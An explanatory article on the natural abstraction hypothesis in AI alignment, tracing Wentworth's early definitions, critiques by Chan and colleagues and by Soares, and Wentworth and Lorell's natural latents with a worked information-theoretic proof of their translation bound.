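# The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: natural latents and the derivation of new concepts

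## What the hypothesis claims, and the probability theory behind it

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about where concepts come from. According to it, the physical world lends itself to a fairly small set of high-level summaries, and very different minds (people, other animals, aliens, AI systems) will settle on roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want), proposed the hypothesis. He and David Lorell have since been working to turn it into mathematics.

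The usual example is a gas of sextillions of molecules in a sealed box. Each collision amplifies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so an observer who starts with even a slight error soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules. Only the quantities that collisions don't change remain useful: the total energy (or, equivalently, the temperature), the number of molecules and the volume of the box. Wentworth, in the 2025 update of *The Plan*, stresses that this is a fact about the gas and not the observer, so even a superintelligence with a very different brain would have the same three numbers to work with.

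In this literature, an abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps the information needed for some range of predictions. It is natural if we would expect a wide range of minds to learn and use it. Solid objects provide many candidates. A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but an engineer predicting how a gearbox will move needs only one number per gear, its angle of rotation. About six numbers describe a water bottle's position and orientation, with a few more if the lid can open.

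### Three claims in one

Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the conjecture into three parts:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, meaning that far fewer numbers suffice to express it.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language.
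- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

"Far away" can mean distance in space or time. In an electrical circuit, the motion of molecules inside one resistor has no traceable effect on a distant component, because noise in everything between them wipes it out. The relation between voltage and current survives the noise, and it is what circuit designers write down. Wentworth interprets the history of science the same way. The speed of a sled on a slope could in principle depend on billions of things, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets a consistent result.

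Abstractability and human-compatibility are empirical claims. Wentworth proposed testing them with detailed simulations, by computing what information survives at a distance, seeing how few numbers express it, and checking whether people would recognise those numbers. He hoped to prove theorems about convergence, using experiments to guide which theorems to look for. For example, a researcher could train a predictor in a simulated world whose abstractions are already known, then search for them inside the predictor.

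The wording leaves much open, especially which minds count. When Daniel Filan asked about this in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not yet address it. His working answer a year later was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". That includes brains and neural networks, since both consist of many interacting parts that evolution or training improved in small steps.

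### Shared concepts and the mathematics of shared concepts

In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) distinguish the claim that minds share concepts from the claim that one particular piece of mathematics describes those concepts. They call the first claim, that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, the universality hypothesis. The second is their redundant information hypothesis, on which natural abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system carry at once. For example, any small patch of a gear reveals how fast the whole gear is turning, but not the velocity of a single distant atom.

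Either hypothesis could be true without the other. People and machines might all form the concept of a tree even if the mathematics of redundancy did not identify trees. Or the mathematics might correctly describe which information travels through the world, while minds ignore much of that information.

Chan and colleagues found in 2023 that no theorem in the programme implied any form of universality. They also objected to Wentworth's remark that the low dimensionality of distant information was "basically proven", since none of the theorems dealt with dimension. They advised judging the main claims by examples and experiments. This was sound advice, because a theorem about what information exists in a system cannot by itself show that a given mind will use it.

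Universality is itself a bundle, which Chan and colleagues untie into four sub-claims.

The hypothesis claims that different minds select what they keep track of from the same small pool of information. Every mind is far smaller than the universe, so it must discard almost everything it could know. One mind may track a gear's angle and speed, and another its mass or temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom. The claim would be false if different kinds of mind kept quite different information. For example, people describe a computer chip as a logic circuit, but another mind able to learn that description might in practice use a summary of the electrons that has nothing in common with it.

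The pool of possible concepts also has to be roughly discrete. Suppose that every mind looking at a gear draws only on its speed and temperature, but one tracks the speed plus twice the temperature and another the speed plus three times the temperature. Neither can work out the other's quantity from its own. Because the multiplier could take any value, the possible concepts would form a continuum, and two minds would have no reason to settle on the same one. Chan and colleagues allow concepts to vary a little, because the best summary may shift slightly with a mind's values and surroundings, but not so much that neighbouring concepts overlap.

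Another sub-claim, learnability, is that any general-purpose mind can learn any natural abstraction from a few examples, as someone who has never seen snow can learn the concept after seeing some. If this were false, people and an advanced AI could draw on the same discrete set of concepts, yet each have some that the other could never learn. One acknowledged exception is that a larger mind may follow more detail than a human brain can hold.

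Finally, humans and machine learning models must both belong to the class of minds for which all this holds. Most well-adapted learners could agree with one another while today's neural networks differed from them, for example by sorting photographs by pixel patterns that no animal attends to. The hypothesis does not claim that humans already use every natural abstraction, and there may be many that no human has yet had any use for.

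A more recent essay, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), accepts that minds converge but offers a different reason. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs look alike because each lineage had to move fast through water, but the resemblance also depended on their all having a backbone. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same sea without one and have a very different shape. On this view, concepts converge when learners face similar pressures in similar surroundings, and may diverge if the architecture or the training changes. One reader of the essay replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are close to universal. That reply is fair for concepts like "solid object" but much less obviously so for concepts like "promise". Agreement between two learners of similar build and training is weak evidence that the concept lies in the world,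 weaker than agreement between learners with little in common.

### Why the idea arose in AI alignment

People care about trees, cars, music and other people, not about the states of the quantum fields that physics uses to describe them. So anyone who wants to give a machine a goal has to state it in high-level concepts, and the machine can interpret the goal as intended only if it has those concepts or others that translate into them. Wentworth became interested in abstraction when he ran into this problem while trying to say what an agent is and what it would mean for one to have values. If the hypothesis holds, a capable AI system will contain most of the concepts that people care about without anyone having put them there, and researchers could hope to find them and refer to them. Chan and colleagues point out that this would help even if human values as a whole were not a natural abstraction,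 because the things people value might still be natural abstractions.

### The puzzle of agreement

There is an old philosophical reason to expect otherwise, which is that evidence often fails to settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised the possibility that science as a whole is in this position. The thesis he formulated in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975) is roughly that every scientific theory has a rival that fits all the same observations but contradicts it.

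Quine saw that two theories are not real rivals if they differ only in wording. Swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook produces a book that contradicts the original sentence by sentence, but the man in the street would rightly say that it contains the same theory in different words. Quine therefore asked for rivals that no reinterpretation of the vocabulary could reconcile, and he left open whether these always exist. *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* (Johannesson, 2022) proves that they do for every consistent theory that posits infinitely many theoretical entities and whose axioms a mechanical procedure could list. The proof concerns only which rivals exist as a matter of logic. The natural abstraction hypothesis depends on which of them a working mind would ever arrive at, and the proof does not address that.

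People do understand each other, which counts against Quine. Babies learn a word like "apple" from one or two examples. On AXRP, Wentworth roughly estimated how many examples they would need if they had no prior leaning towards any meaning. If an image contains a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images, and each way of dividing them into apples and non-apples is a candidate meaning for the word. A labelled example supplies at most one bit, so the learner would need about 2^1,000,000 examples. Babies must therefore have ruled out nearly all the candidate meanings before hearing the word.

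The calculation convincingly shows that babies start with a strong bias towards some concepts over others, and that adults share this bias. It does not show whether the bias comes from the structure of the world or from the brains that all humans inherit, so Chan and colleagues count similarity between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general.

A mind can also perform well without having recognisable concepts. Wentworth observed that a system could encrypt all its inputs, decrypt its results at the last step, and still behave optimally, even though everything in between would look like noise. He had no theorem showing that evolution and training favour natural abstractions, but he expected them to, because both select for strategies that keep working when the data or the system's parameters change slightly.

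Wentworth and Lorell (2025) state Quine's problem mathematically in *Natural Latents*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make exactly the same predictions about some part of the world but may explain it with different hidden variables. They ask under what conditions Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's. Answering this requires a few tools from probability and information theory.

### Observables and latents

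*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an explanatory essay on Wentworth and Lorell's work, describes the programme's working assumption that a mind which predicts its surroundings well will behave approximately as if it reasoned with probabilities, whatever its neurons or circuits are doing. Nobody in the programme supposes that brains contain tables of probabilities.

A random variable is a quantity that can take several values, each with some probability. Observables, written X1, X2 and so on, are the random variables whose joint distribution the agents agree on. A latent is a variable that an agent adds to its model to explain the observables. Intelligence is a familiar example, because psychologists infer it from test scores and cannot measure it directly. A ball is also a latent, because a toddler receives a stream of colours and pressures and infers "this ball" to make sense of them.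 "Balls in general" is a latent too, since nobody has ever seen it. Nearly all concepts are latents in this sense. They also depend on the surroundings, so visitors from another planet might arrive without the concept of a ball and acquire it by observing ours.

One example can illustrate all the remaining definitions. A room is either warm or cold, with even odds. Two sensors hang in opposite corners. Each reports "warm" or "cold" and is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The readings are the observables X1 and X2. The room's state is a latent, written Λ. Both sensors report "warm" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41, and the other cases follow in the same way.

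| | X2 = warm | X2 = cold |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = warm | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| X1 = cold | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Two variables are independent if the probability of any pair of values is the product of the separate probabilities. The sensors are not: each reports "warm" half the time, so independence would require 0.25 in every cell. But if the room is in fact warm, both report "warm" with probability 0.81, which is exactly 0.9 × 0.9. The readings are conditionally independent given Λ:

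P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. The room's state accounts for everything the sensors have in common, so an observer who knows that state can't use one reading to better guess the other.

### Measuring information

Entropy measures uncertainty. The entropy of a variable X, in bits, is H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), summed over the values X can take. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) If a room is equally likely to be warm or cold, its state has an entropy of 1 bit. If the room is warm 90% of the time, the entropy is only 0.469 bits, because its state is easier to predict.

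Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once you know X. It is zero exactly when X fixes the value of Y, so a small value means that X nearly determines Y. After one sensor reading, the odds on the state of the room are 90 to 10, so H(Λ|X1) = 0.469 bits. With three sensors in the same corner, the conditional entropy falls to 0.138 bits, and with five it falls to 0.043 bits.

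Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). A single sensor carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the room. It carries only 0.320 bits about the other sensor, because the two are linked only through the room and each adds its own noise.

To compare two distributions over the same variables, the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

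D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits needed to describe data from P with a code designed for Q. Let P be the table above, and let Q wrongly treat the sensors as independent, with 0.25 in every cell. Then D(P‖Q) = 0.82 × log₂(0.41/0.25) + 0.18 × log₂(0.09/0.25) = 0.320 bits. This equals the mutual information between the sensors, because mutual information is the KL divergence between a joint distribution and the product of its marginal distributions. The order of P and Q matters, since D(Q‖P) is 0.380 bits.

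### Bayes nets as equations

A Bayes net is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows between them. Many textbooks use one to build a distribution. Wentworth and Lorell take the distribution as given and treat the diagram as an equation that it may or may not satisfy. The rule is that the joint probability must equal a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on the variables whose arrows point at it. For the diagram X1 ← Λ → X2 the equation is

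P(Λ, X1, X2) = P(Λ) × P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ)

which is the mediation condition again. The sensors satisfy it exactly. An arrow only permits a dependence and does not require one, so three wholly unrelated variables would satisfy this diagram too.

Real systems rarely satisfy such equations exactly, so a diagram's approximation error is defined as the KL divergence between the true distribution and the product the diagram specifies. For a diagram of X1 and X2 with no arrow between them and no latent, the error is the 0.320 bits just computed.

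Wentworth and Lorell write Y ← X → Y, with the same variable at both ends, to express that X determines Y. The diagram requires two copies of Y to be independent given X. Since the two copies always agree, they can be independent only if knowing X leaves no uncertainty about Y. The diagram's error is H(Y|X), which is 0.469 bits for Λ ← X1 → Λ, the claim that a single sensor determines the state of the room.

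These tools are enough to build a small version of Quine's problem. Alice explains the readings by the state of the room. Bob has no notion of a room. In his model the left sensor reports "warm" or "cold" at random, and the right sensor copies it 82% of the time. Since 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, Bob's model yields exactly the same table as Alice's, and no number of further readings from the two sensors could show either model to be wrong. Yet Alice's variable is not a function of Bob's, because someone who knows only the left sensor's report still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the state of the room. If each corner has five sensors and Bob treats all five on the left as his source, the uncertainty falls to 0.043 bits, and Bob can almost determine the state of the room even though his model has no such concept. Natural latents, the central objects of Wentworth and Lorell's theory, are variables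 that can be recovered in this way whatever model the other agent has, so long as that model also explains why the observables go together.

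## Early definitions: information that survives distance and resampling

Before natural latents, Wentworth tried three definitions of a natural abstraction. In 2020 and 2021, he defined it as the information about one part of the world that still matters far away from that part. In February 2022, he defined it as the information that survives when someone repeatedly discards parts of a system and fills them in again from the rest. In December 2022, he defined it as the smallest latent that accounts for everything the parts have in common. He expected all three definitions to pick out the same summaries.

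### Information at a distance

Let X be one part of a larger system, such as a gear in a gearbox. A function f(X) summarises X at a distance if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y far away from X

Given f(X), the remaining details of X do not help predict anything distant. Statisticians call such a function a sufficient statistic. Wentworth's slides for the Topos Institute, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, present this as what people usually do when they abstract in daily life. For the gear, f(X) is its rotation, because the jiggling of individual atoms has no detectable effect at the far end of the gearbox.

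In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth asked what kind of information can survive being passed through many steps. The name comes from the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is "warm" or "cold" with equal probability, and each player mishears it as the other word 10% of the time. The first listener has 0.531 bits of information about the original message, the second 0.320, the fifth 0.079 and the tenth 0.008. But if no player ever adds or drops a word, the last player knows the number of words as well as the first did.

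In a physical system, layers of matter take the place of the players. The heat of a toaster reaches a distant thermometer through one layer of air after another. Because physical influences are local, each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. Such a sequence, X0 → X1 → X2 → …, is a Markov chain. Successive snapshots of a gas also form a Markov chain.

Now let f_t(X_t) = P(X0 | X_t), the probabilities that an observer of layer t would give to the possible starting states. The theorem has two parts. First, f_t(X_t) contains all the information in layer t about X0. This is nearly true by definition. Second, f_t(X_t) converges to a limit as t grows. The proof, which Chan and colleagues later wrote out in full, goes like this:

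1. Passing a message on cannot add information about the original, so I(X0; X_t) never rises. It cannot fall below zero either, so if it starts out finite it must approach some limit.
2. Far enough along the chain, I(X0; X_t) and I(X0; X_t+k) therefore differ by less than any small number ε, however large k is.
3. This difference equals I(X0; X_t | X_t+k), which is how much the earlier layer could still teach someone about X0 after they had seen the later one.
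4. That quantity is also the average KL divergence between P(X0 | X_t) and P(X0 | X_t+k). Since it is below ε, observers at the two layers assign almost the same probabilities to the starting states.

In Wentworth's description, the surviving information is carried by deterministic constraints, which are quantities that keep the same value from one layer to the next. In the sealed box of gas, these are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

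The match between layers can be approximate. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to the length of an original, each with a random error of typical size σ, and throws the original away. They then do the same with each new piece, and so on. The average length changes with each generation, but by less and less, because each generation has twice as many errors, which partly cancel out. Even after very many generations, the average is within about σ of the original length. Chan and colleagues complained that summaries of the theorem tend to omit such cases and so wrongly suggest that only exactly conserved quantities can travel far.

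Wentworth writes in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) that the telephone theorem was the main foundation of his mathematics for about a year and a half. One reader, in a self-described "uncharitable summary", called the mathematics "pretty tautological": to predict X0 from a distant layer, you need only keep the probabilities that the layer gives you for X0, and you can't go on losing information forever. That is a fair account of the theorem as stated. The theorem doesn't help find quantities like temperature and volume in a system where nobody has identified them yet.

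The same reader noticed that the theorem's direction is inconvenient. An engineer wants to know what to remember about a nearby gear to predict many distant things, but the theorem describes what increasingly distant layers reveal about a single fixed target, X0.

The theorem's largest gap, which Chan and colleagues objected to, is that it doesn't limit how many numbers are needed to represent the surviving information. For example, if every layer in a chain is a perfect copy of the last, the theorem is satisfied and every detail survives. Wentworth later accepted the objection. He had assumed from his experience of physics that there would be few deterministic constraints, and he conceded that this is arguably false in general.

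The evidence that this information is low-dimensional comes from examples. In an early simulation, Wentworth linked 1,000 normally distributed variables at random, giving each possible link a 5% chance, and looked at 100 of them. With strong enough links, a single shared number accounted for about 98.9% of the correlation. With weak links, the variables were nearly independent, and the change between the two regimes was abrupt. However, the network was linear and had no real notion of distance, so it was very different from a physical system such as a gearbox.

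### Redundancy and resampling

The telephone theorem also requires a choice of layers, and different choices can preserve different things. Wentworth's second definition does without them. He noticed that people can learn a good abstraction in many places and use it in many places. Anyone who cuts open one pencil and finds graphite can predict what is inside the next. This is the idea behind the redundant information hypothesis, and resampling gives it an exact form:

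1. Start with variables X1, …, Xn and a value for each, drawn from their joint distribution.
2. Pick one variable at random and discard its value.
3. Draw a new value for it from its distribution given the current values of all the others.
4. Repeat the last two steps for a long time.

The redundant information is the information that the final values still contain about the initial ones. It is written I(X⁰; X^∞), where X⁰ is all the initial values together and X^∞ is the final values.

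Suppose each variable is the genome of a different person, and we repeatedly discard one genome and draw a replacement that fits the rest. Wherever all the others have the sequence ATGAA, the replacement will have it too. If 10% of them carry a mutation, the replacement will carry it with roughly 10% probability. After many rounds, the information specific to each original person is lost, but what their genomes had in common remains. The same happens when the variables are patches of about a hundred atoms in a gear. A redrawn patch has new atomic motions, but on average they match the rotation of the rest of the gear.

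Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the samples to stop depending on the starting point as soon as possible, whereas Wentworth wanted to know what information about the starting point survives the resampling.

In a finite system, often no information survives repeated resampling. Suppose we resample a coin toss and its written record in turn, each given the other. If the record is always right, the original outcome lasts forever. If it is wrong 10% of the time, almost no trace of the original toss remains after 100 rounds. More generally, if every combination of values has nonzero probability, the starting values eventually stop affecting the result.

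Wentworth's solution was to consider systems with infinitely many variables, where this can take infinitely long. But the answer then depends on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds grows faster. For example, if a stick is measured 10,000 times with a typical error of 1 mm, redrawing its length from the measurements shifts the length by about 0.01 mm, and redrawing all the measurements from the length shifts their average by about as much. After 100 such shifts the length has wandered by about 0.1 mm, and after a million by about 10 mm. The length is a stable abstraction only if the measurements far outnumber the shifts. Wentworth explicitly left the proper treatment of these limits to a future mathematician.

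Let F stand for everything that resampling preserves. Wentworth argued that F alone can replace all the different telephone summaries because, given F, the information that one layer has about another falls to zero as more layers separate them, whichever sequence of layers you choose. He reasoned that information can cross many layers only if it can be computed from each layer separately. If so, redrawing a variable in one layer does not destroy the information, because the other layers still hold it. In the gear, once you know the overall rotation, knowing how one patch rattles does not help you predict how a distant patch rattles. Chan and colleagues gave a similar sketch for the claim that F contains every telephone summary, but they did not formalise it and were not certain that a proof exists.

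They also described a case where the definition includes too much information. If a system consists of pairs of identical variables, resampling one variable at a time preserves every detail, because each variable's value can be recovered from its copy. Resampling several at once would help, but nobody had a principled rule for how many.

### The minimal latent

The first two definitions concern the world and leave minds out. For the third, Wentworth imagined agents who agree on the observables but are free to explain them with different latents, as Alice and Bob do. He asked whether there is a latent so economical that every other agent's latent must contain the same information. A minimal latent Λ* has to satisfy two conditions:

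- The observables are independent given Λ*, so that P(X1, …, Xn | Λ*) = P(X1 | Λ*) × … × P(Xn | Λ*).
- If the observables are also independent given some other latent Λ, then P(X1, …, Xn | Λ, Λ*) = P(X1, …, Xn | Λ). Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about the observables from Λ*.

Without the second condition, the concept of a tree could consist of every fact about every tree. The trees are trivially independent given those facts, but the concept would be useless.

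A minimal latent Λ* can contain only redundant information. With two observables, if you know X1, learning X2 can't change your view of X1, so X1 itself counts as a latent that makes the pair independent. By the second condition, X1 must then contain everything Λ* reveals about the pair. The same reasoning applies to X2, so both observables must contain that information. With more observables, all but one of them can serve as the latent. Whichever one is left out, the others must still contain everything Λ* reveals, so redrawing any single observable leaves that information intact.

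However, a minimal latent may not exist. For example, the two temperature sensors in opposite corners of a room have none. Their readings are independent given the state of the room, but they are also independent given the left reading alone, which lacks some of the information that the room's state gives about the right reading. The room's state is therefore not minimal. No other latent is minimal either, because two sensors that sometimes disagree share no perfectly redundant information. In general, a minimal latent exists only if the perfectly redundant information is enough to make the observables independent.

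Wentworth responded by relaxing the first condition for infinite systems, requiring only that any finite group of observables be nearly independent of all but finitely many others. This fits trees rather well, since two oaks may resemble each other in ways that the general concept of a tree doesn't explain. He then argued that in infinite systems whose parts interact only with a few neighbours, all three definitions give the same summaries, and he counted this agreement among his main mathematical evidence. The agreement is encouraging because the definitions start from such different ideas, but the arguments for it were sketches and apply only to infinite systems.

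### The hope for a simple formula

All three definitions identify which information to keep but don't give a compact way to write it down. For instance, P(X0 | X_t) is a probability distribution with a number for every possible starting state. Wentworth hoped that a classical theorem of statistics would give a shorter form.

Suppose you want to estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from a long list of samples. You can throw the list away once you have computed the mean and variance of the samples. Those two numbers are enough, whether there are ten samples or ten million. Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, investigated when such a short summary exists, as Pitman and Darmois did independently at around the same time. Their theorem applies to independent samples from a single distribution. If the summary stays the same length however many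 samples there are, then the distribution must belong to the exponential family, which means that it has the form

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) × exp[f(Θ) · Σ g(Xi)] × Π h(Xi)

Here Θ stands for the unknown parameters. The function g turns each sample into a short list of numbers, f turns the parameters into a list of the same length, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The samples carry information about the parameters only through the sum Σ g(Xi), which is the summary. For the normal distribution, g(x) is the pair (x, x²).

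Wentworth's *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* extends the theorem to variables that are neither independent nor identically distributed, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others. Each g may then depend on a variable and its parents in the Bayes net, but a few variables may not fit the pattern. If the summary consists of D numbers and each variable has at most k others in its immediate neighbourhood, fewer than k²D variables are exceptions. In a circuit built from simple logic gates, k can be 6, so a summary of ten numbers would allow fewer than 360 exceptions, even among a million variables.

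The theorem holds only if the range of possible values does not depend on the parameter, as a reader of Wentworth's post pointed out. If samples are drawn uniformly between zero and an unknown maximum, the largest sample is a complete summary, although the distribution is not in the exponential family. Another reader asked what "dimension" meant, given that one can encode any list of real numbers in a single real number. The proof rules out such encodings by using derivatives, so it applies only to smooth summaries.

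A gas in thermal equilibrium fits the formula exactly. The probability of a state is proportional to exp(−βE), where β depends only on the temperature, and E is a sum of contributions from individual molecules. If every natural abstraction worked this way, one could store each as a few local functions and a few multipliers, and calculations with them would require far less computing power.

*Maxent and Abstractions* (2022) gives Wentworth's two arguments that they do. "Maxent" is short for maximum entropy, and an exponential-family distribution is the most uncertain distribution with certain averages fixed. The first argument builds on the telephone theorem. Each step down the line blends probability distributions, which never lowers entropy, so the final distribution should be as uncertain as the conserved averages allow. Wentworth called this argument hand-wavy, though it checked out numerically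 in small systems. It also doesn't explain why the conserved quantities should be sums of local terms, as the energy of a gas is.

The second argument applies the generalised theorem to a system before and after resampling, with the preserved information F as the summary. It relies on the claim that a resampled system has the same sparse network of direct interactions as the original. Wentworth had published a proof sketch of this claim and had also used it to argue that F mediates between distant parts. The proof was wrong, as he told Chan and colleagues, and he put the chance that the whole exponential-form conjecture was false at 80%.

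Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment research group, found a different weakness. A short summary of the data may not exist even when few numbers describe what distant parts share (a small Θ), though Wentworth had been assuming that it must. For example, the centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is one number, but no fixed-length summary of the samples preserves all the information they contain about it. Soares thought the real puzzle was why short summaries are so common in the world, which the theorem doesn't explain because it assumes that one exists. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap" and admitted that he had kept confusing a small Θ with a short summary.

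The exponential form is also less inevitable than the classical theorem might suggest. The essay *KPD is a weak obstruction* argues that the theorem's result depends mostly on the assumption of independence, and that samples whose order doesn't matter can have short summaries without it. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem* (2022) replaces the usual likelihood with versions that statisticians use when data contain outliers. Under these versions, the distributions with fixed-length summaries are power laws.

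### Objections and replies

The most damaging objection was that the theorems concern infinite limits and useful abstractions do not. Chan and colleagues pointed out that a gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out every trace of it by the time its influence reaches another galaxy. Taken literally, a definition based on information at an infinite distance therefore excludes gears. Soares made the same complaint about windows. He worked through Wentworth's theorem on resampling and found an infinite system in which the mutual information was not the limit of its values in larger and larger finite systems. Since there are only finitely many windows, he couldn't see how the theorem applied to them. The theorem worked only in the infinite case, so he couldn't set the problem aside as a physicist reasonably might when the equations also work in finite cases.

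Wentworth agreed and said that finite approximations had been a major focus of his for a couple of months. He later added that they were harder than he had expected when he wrote the original posts.

He did have one finite result, which Chan and colleagues reported. Suppose n variables together carry information about a target Y, and we remove them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss cannot exceed H(Y), so at some step even the largest loss must be no more than H(Y)/n. If Y has an entropy of 10 bits and there are 1,000 variables, that is 0.01 bits. At that point every remaining variable is nearly dispensable, so any information they still carry about Y is redundant. But they may carry none, as happens when Y records whether an odd number of coins landed heads, because removing a single coin destroys all the information.

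Chan and colleagues also objected that so much of the work was proof sketches. They were able to write out proofs of the telephone theorem and, apart from some technical conditions, the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. They found only rudimentary arguments for redundancy and minimal latents. Wentworth replied that making a definition rigorous before knowing whether it is the right one wastes effort, and that academics work too hard at making their work easy to defend. He has a point, since he later replaced all three definitions. But precision also exposes mistakes, and other parts of the theory had relied on the faulty proof about resampling.

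Another objection was that these definitions ignore how hard information is to extract. An encrypted file contains everything in the original, but it is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Two minds could therefore hold the same information and still be unable to translate each other's concepts. Wentworth accepted this objection too, and said it was the main thing he was working on at the time. He disputed only the objection that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables, arguing that physics favours some divisions over others.

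Soares's review, published in March 2023, was the harshest. He shared Wentworth's ambition and had pursued it himself, hoping that concepts like "window" might prove as unavoidable as the energy of a gas. He did not doubt that Wentworth's theorem was true, but he called the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". He argued that the mathematics did not support Wentworth's plain-English claims that theorems had shown things about the abstractions people use. Soares considered a kinder reading, in which the theorems were meant to be suggestive rather than convincing, but Wentworth rejected it when commenting on a draft.

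Soares was right, judging by the telephone theorem alone. The theorem does not connect the surviving information to human concepts, and Wentworth said he had been "a bit overexcited" when he called it basically proven that this information is low-dimensional. Soares also predicted that any definition loose enough to include windows would allow a vast number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which of them it used. None of the early theorems is evidence against that prediction.

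Wentworth most needed a definition that still worked when its conditions held only approximately and the number of variables was finite. When he and Lorell introduced natural latents, they singled out the handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing.

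## Natural latents and the translation theorem

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for everything a set of observables has in common and that can be inferred from any one of them. Wentworth and Lorell call these two properties mediation and redundancy. Their September 2025 paper applies both to a finite number of observables and measures the error in each property in bits, so the theory no longer depends on infinite limits.

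### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between the observables X1, …, Xn if they are independent given Λ. With two observables, the mediation error is I(X1; X2 | Λ), the information they still share once you know Λ.

A latent Λ′ is a redund if every observable alone determines it. In other words, there are functions f1, …, fn such that

Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) = … = fn(Xn)

The redundancy error for each observable is H(Λ′ | Xi), the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing Xi. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, the observables are small patches of a picture of a bike. The bike's colour is a redund to the extent that each patch alone reveals it.

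A latent can mediate without being a redund. For example, the room's state mediates perfectly between the sensors, but one reading leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about that state.

A redund can also fail to mediate. Suppose two people watch the same roll of a fair die and each writes down the number. You can tell from either note whether the number is even, so "even or odd" is a redund. But if you know only that the number is even, it could be 2, 4 or 6, and you can still learn exactly what is on one note by reading the other, so the notes still share log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

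Each condition also has a trivial solution. X1 always mediates between X1 and X2, and a constant is always a redund because you can work it out from anything. Wentworth and Lorell explained in an earlier version of the theory that a mediator must include all the information the observables share even partially, while a redund can include only information they share fully. A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, as the number on the die is for the two notes.

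The definition here is deterministic. Under the stochastic version, someone who has seen every observable may still be uncertain about the latent. Lorell's computer-checked proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) shows that, for two observables, whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one whose total error is larger by at most a constant factor.

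### Every mediator determines every redund

The main theorem concerns two latents over the same observables. If Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is a redund, then Λ determines Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediator as a pipe between X1 and X2, through which any information they share must have passed. X1 and X2 each contain a copy of Λ′, so Λ′ must have passed through the pipe too, and anyone who can see inside the pipe can read it.

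When the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem becomes a bound:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X1) + H(Λ′ | X2)

The left side is how uncertain you remain about the redund when you know the mediator. The right side is the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem by combining Bayes-net diagrams and adding up the errors at each step. The essay *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* points out that ordinary information theory gives a much shorter proof. Its main tool is the chain rule, by which the information that two variables together give about a third is the information from one of them plus whatever the other adds. The derivation can go like this:

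1. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X1 removes and the part that it leaves: H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X1).
2. Knowing more never increases uncertainty on average, so H(Λ′ | Λ, X1) ≤ H(Λ′ | X1). This is the redundancy error for X1.
3. A pair of variables reveals at least as much as one of them, so I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(X2, Λ′; X1 | Λ).
4. By the chain rule, I(X2, Λ′; X1 | Λ) = I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(X1; Λ′ | Λ, X2). The first term on the right is the mediation error.
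5. Nothing can reveal more about Λ′ than there is left to learn, so I(X1; Λ′ | Λ, X2) ≤ H(Λ′ | Λ, X2) ≤ H(Λ′ | X2). This is the redundancy error for X2.

Adding the pieces gives the bound. If all three errors are zero, H(Λ′ | Λ) is also zero, so Λ determines Λ′. The same argument works for any two of a larger set of observables.

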